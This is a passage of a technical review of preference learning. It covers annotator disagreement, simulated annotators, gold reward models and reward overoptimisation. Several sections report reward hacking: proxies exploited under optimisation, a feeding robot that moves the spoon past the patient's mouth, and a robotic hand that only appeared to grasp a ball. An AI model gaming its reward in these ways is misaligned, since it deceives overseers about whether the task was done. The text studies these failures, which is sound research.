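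The benefit of a third option is less clear. If each accuracy comes from the 256 evaluation examples listed in the settings, its standard error is about 3 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 7 and 3 points on the two opposite personalities and fell by 2 on the third, and the paper reports no repeated runs. A choice among three phrases carries more information than a choice between two, so the third option might have helped even without any opposites. Repeating the test on a population with no opposites would show how much of the gain comes from solving the identification problem. Even with three-way choices, accuracy on the opposites stayed 18 or 19 points below that of models trained with known personalities. The experiment used only one population size, so it does not show whether a larger one would close the gap.

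EM-DPO also requires the number of groups to be set in advance. The researchers used validation data from each personality to choose four groups, although the population had three.

In another experiment, each simulated person answered 32 opinion questions, with answers drawn from polling data for Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. This gave the algorithm much more evidence about which people belonged to the same group. EM-DPO produced larger average margins than ordinary DPO for all four countries, but its accuracy was higher for two countries and lower for the other two, by at most 3 points.

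### Asking twice and allowing abstention

All these results rely on a formula for each person's choices. Saravanan and colleagues ask what labels can show without such a formula. They consider a single pair of outputs and let each person have any probability of picking A, picking B or having no preference. When the form offers only A and B, people with no preference pick at random.

They define three quantities, scoring a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1 and no preference as 0. The overall lean μ is the average score. The lasting disagreement τ is the variance of individual people's average scores. The third, α, is the probability that a randomly chosen person expresses no preference when allowed to. The table gives their values for the three populations that could produce an even split.

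| Population | Lean μ | Lasting disagreement τ | No preference α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks a side, but changes their mind at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two equal groups with firm, opposite preferences | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right response differs in each case. A developer might average out the noise in the first population, personalise the system for the second and collect better feedback from the third. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices determine μ and nothing more. Given μ, the other quantities can take any non-negative values for which

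α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

For example, if A wins 73% of the time, μ is 0.46. Lasting disagreement could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.79, and the share with no preference anywhere from 0 to 0.54.

Asking the same person twice determines τ. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the person's two answers, then

τ = Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[Y₁Y₂] − (E[Y])²,

where E[Y] is the average label across the population. To see why, take a person whose average score is m. If the two answers are independent given that person's tastes, their product averages m². Averaging over people and subtracting the square of the overall mean leaves the variance of m. When people with firm, opposite preferences answer twice, they always agree with themselves, so the covariance is 1. When people answer at random, it is 0.

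If people can abstain, researchers can determine α directly by counting those who do. They still can't determine τ, because a single answer from each person doesn't distinguish people with firm, opposing preferences from people who change their minds. Determining all three quantities requires both kinds of extra label.

Repeated answers would also resolve the counterexample about detail. A person with weight b who compares answers one unit apart has an average score of tanh(b/2), so τ is tanh²(b/2) in a population split equally between b and −b. The last column of the earlier table comes from this formula. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that learning one person's weights from pairs takes at least as many different comparisons as there are features. Far fewer are enough to learn the distribution across the population. Single answers give the odd moments of the weights, such as the average,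 and repeated answers give the even ones. Under the linear model and the conditions of Fox and colleagues' theorem, two answers per person can therefore substitute for a third option.

### A simulation with 512 ordinary labels

Saravanan and colleagues tested whether these extra labels could guide a developer's response. They simulated 360 comparisons, 120 of each of three types. The first type had little lasting disagreement and few people without a preference (τ = α = 0.02), so the correct response was to average out noise. The second had strong lasting disagreement (τ = 0.35), so the correct response was to personalise. In the third, many people had no preference (α = 0.35), so the correct response was to ask for better feedback. All three types had the same set of values for μ, so ordinary labels could not help tell them apart.

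Each comparison received 512 ordinary labels, between 2 and 64 pairs of repeated answers, and the same number of answers with abstention allowed. The researchers estimated τ and α and used a threshold of 0.15 for each to choose a response. They repeated the simulation 250 times.

With ordinary labels alone, the rule always averaged out noise and was right for one third of the comparisons. With only repeats or only abstention added, it could never identify one type of comparison, so its accuracy could not exceed two thirds. Saravanan and colleagues report that with both additions, the rule reliably recovered all three responses.

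Reliability depends on the number of extra labels. For evenly split comparisons, a binomial calculation gives an average accuracy of about 82% with 16 of each kind and 93% with 64. Most of the remaining errors come from τ. With 64 repeats, about one in six comparisons with little lasting disagreement would still, by chance, appear to need personalisation. For a 95% chance of getting all 360 comparisons right, the paper's guarantee requires far more labels, about 20,000 repeated pairs and 81,000 ordinary labels per comparison, though such guarantees usually overstate what is needed.

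The simulation checks the formulas on data that satisfy their assumptions, and involves no reward model. Few preference datasets could supply 512 labels for each pair, but the average τ across a dataset can be estimated with far fewer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that two different people disagree more often than one person disagrees with themselves, by exactly τ/2. A developer could therefore estimate the average τ by showing each pair to one person twice and to another person once. With 10,000 pairs, the estimate would have a standard error of at most 0.014.

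Real annotators could violate these assumptions. People may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent. If half of an undecided population did this, the estimated τ would be 0.5 instead of 0. Spacing the questions out would help, but people's tastes might change in the meantime. People without a preference may also not choose at random. Suppose they make up 40% of the population and pick the longer answer 75% of the time. Even if everyone else is evenly divided, the longer answer then wins 60% of comparisons. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if the size of such a bias is unknown, forced choices no longer determine even μ.

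Two people who interpret the labelling instructions differently will disagree just as consistently as two people with different values, so lasting disagreement doesn't necessarily reflect different values.

### Separating two coffee drinkers without names

Despite the counterexample, Dumoulin and colleagues separated their iced-coffee and hot-coffee drinkers using only anonymous pairs. They made two copies of a pretrained model, one to represent each drinker's density, and added a little random noise so the copies would not stay identical. To predict a label, the method takes a weighted average of the probabilities that each drinker would prefer A. Training uses the usual cross-entropy loss on this average, so the two copies can fit conflicting labels by specialising.

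In the published plots, the two copies match the two drinkers' densities, and their weighted sum matches the combined density. The model averages the drinkers' choice probabilities, which is how the simulation produced the labels.

The drinkers are easier to separate than the people in the counterexample because they are not exact opposites. Both prefer lukewarm coffee to scalding coffee, and they agree on about 56% of pairs of temperatures drawn uniformly from the range. The labels from those pairs are nearly unanimous, which rules out a large group of indifferent people. The drinkers' unequal shares, 40% and 60%, would not be enough by themselves to separate them, because the population split 60% to 40% on the question about detail produces labels identical to those of a mostly indifferent population.

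Knowing that there are exactly two drinkers also helps. With m temperatures, the two sets of scores and one share amount to 2m − 1 unknowns, and the data supply m(m − 1)/2 choice probabilities. Five temperatures give ten probabilities for nine unknowns, and a hundred temperatures give 4,950 probabilities for 199 unknowns. Having more equations than unknowns makes a unique answer plausible for most pairs of drinkers but does not guarantee one, and drinkers with exactly opposite tastes are an exception. If the number of drinkers were unknown, the researcher could keep adding drinkers to the model until it fitted almost any data.

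The shares should be easy to estimate. The drinkers favour different coffees in about 44% of pairs, or about 14,300 labels if the dataset is the same size as in the single-annotator test. If the peaks were known, these labels would give the iced drinker's share a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. But Dumoulin and colleagues show only one fit and report no numerical error. The method also depends on the two copies diverging during training, and one successful run doesn't show how often that happens.

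The same approach failed in the paper's language-model test, where one simulated annotator had learned from short sentences and the other from long ones. The paper does not explain why, but this population is closer to the counterexample because the annotators had equal shares and nearly opposite tastes in length. Under the test's choice rule, the short-sentence annotator preferred short sentences to long ones almost 100% of the time and the long-sentence annotator did so 5% of the time, so the pooled labels favoured short sentences in only 53% of comparisons. The annotators may still have agreed about other qualities, such as fluency, and that agreement could in principle make it possible to tell them apart. But learning to do so from 32,768 comparisons of whole sentences is much harder than fitting two curves over a range of temperatures.

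Dumoulin and colleagues suggest giving the model each annotator's identity, or characteristics such as age and location that might predict their preferences. An identity helps only if the annotator labels several comparisons, because a name attached to a single label adds no information about that person's tastes.

### A distribution of utilities for each output

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that does not require the number of groups. Distributional preference learning gives each output a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each output, and the probability that A beats B is

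Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other version, the model spreads each output's probability over a fixed set of utility values. Both aim to capture the variation caused by hidden context, which should remain even with unlimited data.

They tried the method on their one-dimensional test, in which outputs below 0.8 have the same utility for everyone and each output a above 0.8 is worth either 2a or 0, depending on the person. Their plot correctly shows high variances above 0.8, where people's utilities differ.

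The method can detect that people disagree about an output by comparing it with outputs whose utilities are fixed below 0.8. The output with an average utility of 0.9 wins half its comparisons against the output at 0.1 and half against the one at 0.7. A single score with ordinary noise could not explain this, since an output evenly matched with the one at 0.7 should beat the one at 0.1 more often. A distribution can explain it if half of the probability lies below the fixed utilities and half above them. But no fixed utility is above 0.8, so the labels cannot determine how far above that level the upper half lies. An upper value of 0.9 would produce the same labels as the true value of 1.8. The method therefore cannot recover the output's average utility, which is consistent with the impossibility theorem.

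The formula also assumes that the utilities of the two outputs in a comparison are drawn independently, as if one person judged A and another judged B, but the same hidden variable affects both. For example, when the hidden variable is favourable, the outputs at 0.9 and 1 are worth 1.8 and 2, so the output at 1 wins. When it is unfavourable, both are worth 0 and the choice is random. Overall, the output at 1 wins 75% of the time. With independent draws from the correct distributions, it would win only 62.5% of the time, because the model would sometimes compare a favourable 0.9 with an unfavourable 1. To fit the labels perfectly, the model would therefore have to learn the wrong distributions. This hardly matters in the test, because only 4% of pairs have both outputs above 0.8.

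It matters more when people disagree about most outputs. In the population with opposite tastes in detail, every comparison splits evenly, and the model can fit the labels by giving every answer the same mean. Any standard deviations then fit equally well, so the ones it learns depend on the starting weights and the training procedure. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not establish when their method estimates the distributions accurately.

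They also use the method to measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset. Their measure, r², is the share of the variation in utility that the outputs explain. On HH-RLHF, the mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 when trained on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels, and 0.53 on both. The drop correctly reflects a conflict in the combined labels. But random errors would also lower r², and Saravanan and colleagues' theorem implies that no analysis of single anonymous labels can separate the two causes without further assumptions.

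A fitted distribution may be useful for some purposes even if it does not match the distribution of people's tastes. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored responses to jailbreak prompts by the 1st percentile of each fitted distribution, which gave high-variance responses low scores. In the version that uses fixed utility values, this reduced the share of prompts for which the harmful response scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model. The cautious score penalises any response that attracts conflicting labels, whether or not differing tastes caused the conflict.

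## Language models as simulated annotators

A language model gives every possible sentence a probability, so it can act as a simulated annotator with a known outcome density over text. Similarly, a large reward model's scores can serve as the truth for a smaller one to learn. These tests involve real text and networks like those used in practice. But most of them judge a reward model by the outputs it leads to, which can improve a great deal even if the reward model has not recovered the annotator's preferences.

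### Annotators with a preferred sentence length

Dumoulin and colleagues trained their short-sentence and long-sentence annotators on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a standard collection of English sentences. A third language model, trained on all sentences of fewer than 50 tokens, served as the pretrained model and generated the 32,768 pairs that the annotators labelled.

The ordinary Luce choice rule would have given the long-sentence annotator the wrong preferences. A language model multiplies the probabilities of a sentence's tokens, so longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities. Suppose the long model gives a 10-token sentence an average log probability of −4 per token and a 40-token sentence an average of −3. The totals are −40 and −120, so under the Luce rule the annotator almost always picks the short sentence, even though the long one has a higher average log probability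 per token. The model still generates long sentences because there are vastly more possible long sentences than short ones.

Dumoulin and colleagues therefore divided each log probability by the sentence's length, so that A beats B with probability

σ(log p(A)/|A| − log p(B)/|B|),

where |A| is the number of tokens in A. In the example, the long sentence now wins with probability σ(1), or 73%. They add that real preference datasets lean slightly towards longer responses, the opposite of the Luce rule's bias. The table gives their average choice probabilities for short, medium (21 to 29 tokens) and long sentences. The last column averages the two before it.

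| Comparison | Long annotator, Luce rule | Long annotator, normalised | Short annotator, normalised | Pooled, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short beats medium | 92% | 25% | 95% | 60% |
| Short beats long | 97% | 5% | 100% | 53% |
| Medium beats long | 79% | 16% | 98% | 57% |

Dumoulin and colleagues' Theorem 2 also covers this rule, but dividing log-probabilities by length makes the labels much noisier. If one of two 40-token sentences is 55 times as probable as the other, the annotator picks it only 52.5% of the time.

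Dumoulin and colleagues trained the pretrained model on labels from a single annotator whose density was an equal mixture of the short and long models, and its sentence lengths had two peaks. When they trained it on labels pooled from the two annotators, it produced many medium-length sentences. They see this as the same compromise that produced lukewarm coffee.

The explanation is probably more complicated. In the pooled comparisons, medium sentences lose to short ones 60% of the time, so short sentences win most often overall. Lukewarm coffee came first only when the options included temperatures nobody liked, but here no sentences are shorter than the short ones or longer than the long ones. The model had also learned from medium-length sentences in pretraining, so it might have written some of them without preference training. Comparing the trained model with the pretrained one would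 show how many more medium sentences it writes after training on the pooled labels.

The evidence for recovery in the single-annotator case is a histogram of sentence lengths, which would look the same if the model shuffled the words in every sentence. Length is also probably the easiest feature to infer from the labels, since the annotator who prefers short sentences almost always picks a short one over a long one.

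The annotator and the trained model are both language models, so their probabilities already sum to one. A researcher could therefore estimate the KL divergence between them by sampling sentences from the annotator's mixture. This would be a stronger check, but Dumoulin and colleagues do not report it.

### Gold reward models

Nobody can write down a probability density for good answers to open-ended requests, so many researchers treat a large "gold" reward model as the ground truth. They use it to label pairs of responses, train a smaller proxy model on those labels, and then score the outputs the proxy selects with the gold model.

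In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. It always preferred the response it scored higher. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Because noiseless labels don't show how far apart two scores are, the researchers later rescaled the proxies' scores using the gold model's choice probabilities.

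They used each proxy either to pick the best of n responses or as the goal for reinforcement learning. As they optimised harder, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They call this overoptimisation. For best-of-n selection, the average gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original models, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

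One riddle in their appendix asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Choosing from 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Choosing from 1,000, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for individual questions are erratic, though. From 30,000 responses, the proxy picked an answer about a pothole, and the gold score was 0.55.

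Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but α and β didn't follow a clean trend with dataset size, though they did with model size. To check whether the small datasets had allowed too little training, the researchers trained on the same 2,000 comparisons four times. The loss on held-out pairs was 0.684, compared with 0.686 after one pass and 0.693 for random guessing. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655, so adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating old ones.

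Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing trend with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then used each proxy to select from n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each dataset size M, they recorded the highest average gold score over all values of n.

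This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, which was too close to tell the two apart. With larger proxies and noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M). This function grows very slowly, rising by 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and doubling the data again would add less than 3%.

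The formula comes from a simple model in which responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. The best of 2M rewards is on average at most σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean, so no method can gain much more than that from the comparisons. If the KL divergence is limited to K, the gain is also at most σ√(2K).

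Unlike the model, the experiment had the proxies score responses to prompts they had never seen. They could succeed only by generalising, which would be impossible if rewards were independent. Aouad and colleagues represent the overlap between prompts with a single parameter, but the model doesn't explain where the overlap comes from. A good fit therefore supports the formula more than the explanation behind it. The trend must eventually end, because even a perfect reward model cannot do better than the best of 8,192 responses.

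Larger datasets also had more prompts and more training steps. Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Each proxy was trained on its data once, with 600 comparisons per step, so the smallest dataset allowed one step and the largest 500. The gains could come from more labels, more varied prompts or longer training. The earlier check by Gao and colleagues makes training length a less likely explanation, but they used different models and at least 2,000 comparisons.

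Aouad and colleagues report one model for each dataset size and condition. Repeated runs are feasible in this kind of test. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates several rounds of labelling with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and uses eight random seeds for nearly every condition.

### Accurate on held-out pairs, wrong when optimised

A proxy can predict held-out labels well and still produce poor behaviour when a system is trained on it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated control tasks with known rewards. They mixed expert behaviour with varying amounts of random action, labelled every pair of the resulting trajectories using the true reward, and fitted a network to the labels. They then trained a system on the fitted reward and measured how much true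 reward it earned.

Each cell below gives the accuracy on held-out pairs followed by the system's true reward, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 | 52,326 | System trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 93.9%, −13 | 96.2%, −12 | 96.6%, −43 | −6 |
| Feeding a patient | 89.1%, −153 | 96.0%, −45 | 97.6%, −27 | 129 |
| Scratching an itch | 86.9%, −57 | 91.8%, −68 | 92.8%, −47 | 248 |
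| Landing a spacecraft | 92.1%, −5,496 | 93.7%, −6,272 | 94.3%, −747 | 179 |

Accuracy rose with more data in every task, but the true reward improved steadily only for feeding, where the success rate rose from 6% to 60%, compared with 99% for a system trained on the true reward. The reaching robot did worst with the most data. The fitted reward consistently scored the bad behaviour above the behaviour learned from the true reward, so poor training does not explain the bad behaviour in these tasks.

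The feeding robot shows how this happens. In the training data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction usually brought it closer. The network learned to reward the movement instead of closeness to the mouth, and the trained robot carried the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. The held-out pairs came from the same kinds of trajectory as the training pairs, so they hardly tested the network on positions past the mouth.

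The data also grew less than the dataset sizes suggest. The 780 comparisons are all the pairs from 40 trajectories, and the 52,326 are all the pairs from 324, so the number of comparisons grew 67-fold while the number of trajectories grew only eightfold. New pairings of the same trajectories cannot show what happens behind the patient's head.

Tien and colleagues measured this difference in coverage with the EPIC distance. A larger network's distance from the true reward was 0.21 over the training data but 0.71 over the situations reached by the system trained with it. A smaller network's distance was slightly higher over the training data, at 0.23, but lower over the situations its system reached, at 0.60. Fifty rounds of adding comparisons of the trained system's own behaviour did not solve the problem either.

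A fifth task, which rewards a simulated cheetah mainly for running fast, was an exception. With the largest dataset, the fitted reward correctly gave the better runner a higher score. The trained system still performed poorly, but Tien and colleagues attribute that to the reinforcement learning.

Later researchers have studied the same failure, which *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls reward confusion. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always picks the large red box, researchers can't tell from the labels whether size or colour matters, however many they collect. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues therefore attached a short reason to each label, such as that the robot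 had picked up the large box. When they swapped the colours or changed other conditions at test time, their method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives.

In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), Bakshi and Bose found that the effect of more labels can depend on the task. Their simulated robot generates 256 possible plans at each moment, scores them with a learned reward and acts on a weighted average of the plans. A harder search gives the highest-scoring plans more weight. With 500 synthetic labels, a harder search reduced the true reward from 707 to 504 for opening a drawer and from 950 to 436 for sliding a plate. With 2,000 labels, it raised the true reward from 899 to 948 for the drawer but reduced it from 977 to 319 for the plate.

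*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides similar evidence from text. It used a gold model with 32 billion parameters to label about 21,800 pairs of stories for smaller judges. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold labels more often than judges that answered immediately. But story-writing models trained with the judges that answered immediately reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. A limited follow-up with another evaluator was inconclusive.

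### Steering without recovery

A small number of comparisons may be enough to steer a language model because natural text occupies a small part of the space of possible sequences, or because steering does not require recovering the full preference distribution, as Dumoulin and colleagues suggested.

The first explanation fits the paper's own test well, but partly because of the test's design. All three language models learned from the same collection of sentences. If they had learned it perfectly, the short annotator's density would be the pretrained model's density restricted to sentences of up to 20 tokens, and similarly for the long annotator. The pretrained model would then only have to change how often it wrote sentences of each length. At one bit per label, 32,768 labels contain at most four kilobytes of information, which is plenty for that adjustment but very little for describing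 a density over text from scratch. Real annotators' preferences may differ from a pretrained model's output in far more complicated ways.

The second explanation has mathematical support. Suppose a developer shifts a model's outputs towards higher fitted scores by weighting each output by e^(ηr), where r is the score and η controls the strength. Bakshi and Bose prove that for small shifts, the average true reward rises by approximately

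√2 · ρ · σ · √K,

where ρ is the correlation between the fitted and true rewards over the original outputs, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and K is the KL divergence from the original model. For normally distributed rewards, the formula is exact. A fitted reward with a correlation of only 0.5 explains a quarter of the variation in the true reward, yet at K = 2 it improves the outputs by a full standard deviation.

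They also prove that the true reward keeps rising only while the two rewards are positively correlated among the outputs that currently have the most weight. A reward model can therefore guide optimisation well at first and then fail because it misranks the outputs it scores highest. The fall in gold scores found by Gao and colleagues is consistent with this. Best-of-n selection only chooses from text that the original model generated, so the proxies must have misscored some of that text. Even if natural text occupies a small region, the proxies had not recovered the gold model's preferences throughout it.

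Label noise also affects steering and recovery differently. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets. The fitted reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards one half. If an annotator picks A over B 90% of the time, flipping 30% of the labels reduces A's share to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. The labels still favour A, but the implied ratio of the two densities falls from 9 to about 1.9.

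In the same datasets, adding comparisons gave modest gains in accuracy on similar held-out pairs and often none on RewardBench, a broader set of tests. For safety, 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF worked better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. A developer may therefore need only a small, relevant dataset to steer a model, but that dataset may not be enough to recover the annotators' preferences.

### What a simulated annotator leaves out

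In a gold-reward test, a proxy that copies the gold model's mistakes counts as a success. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup therefore leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The labels favored the apparent grasp, so a reward model that recovered those preferences perfectly would have rewarded it too.

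The gold model may also represent people's preferences imperfectly. Raychev and colleagues' gold model agreed with rankings based on Reddit votes for 79% of held-out story pairs, but they did not check whether it agreed with people about the stories the trained models wrote. Gold and proxy models can also make the same mistakes. Raychev and colleagues built both from the Qwen3 family, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlations between reward models may make their own results less applicable to human labels.

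Simulated disagreement is simpler than human disagreement. Shen and colleagues cite studies in which annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time on general instructions and agreed with the collected preferences 76% of the time on summaries. In the noisy version of their test, Aouad and colleagues flipped a similar share of labels, 33.6%, but the flips were independent, and the probability of each depended only on the difference in gold scores. Those labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Human disagreement can also come from lasting differences in taste, misread instructions or fatigue, which a gold model with one score per response does not represent.

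Bakshi and Bose compared pairs of robot videos without seeing the true rewards, and answered "can't tell" for 13% to 18% of the pairs. On the drawer pairs they did decide, their choices matched the true ranking about 98% of the time. Across all pairs, the simulated annotator matched it 86% to 88% of the time.

Their human labels nevertheless led to worse results on the drawer task. With 500 synthetic labels, the hardest search left the drawer shut in 9 of 20 runs. With 300 human labels, it left the drawer shut in all 20, and 500 human labels did no better. On the plate task, the planner exploited errors in the reward less with human labels than with synthetic ones. Simulated annotators therefore made the drawer task look easier than it was and the plate task look harder.
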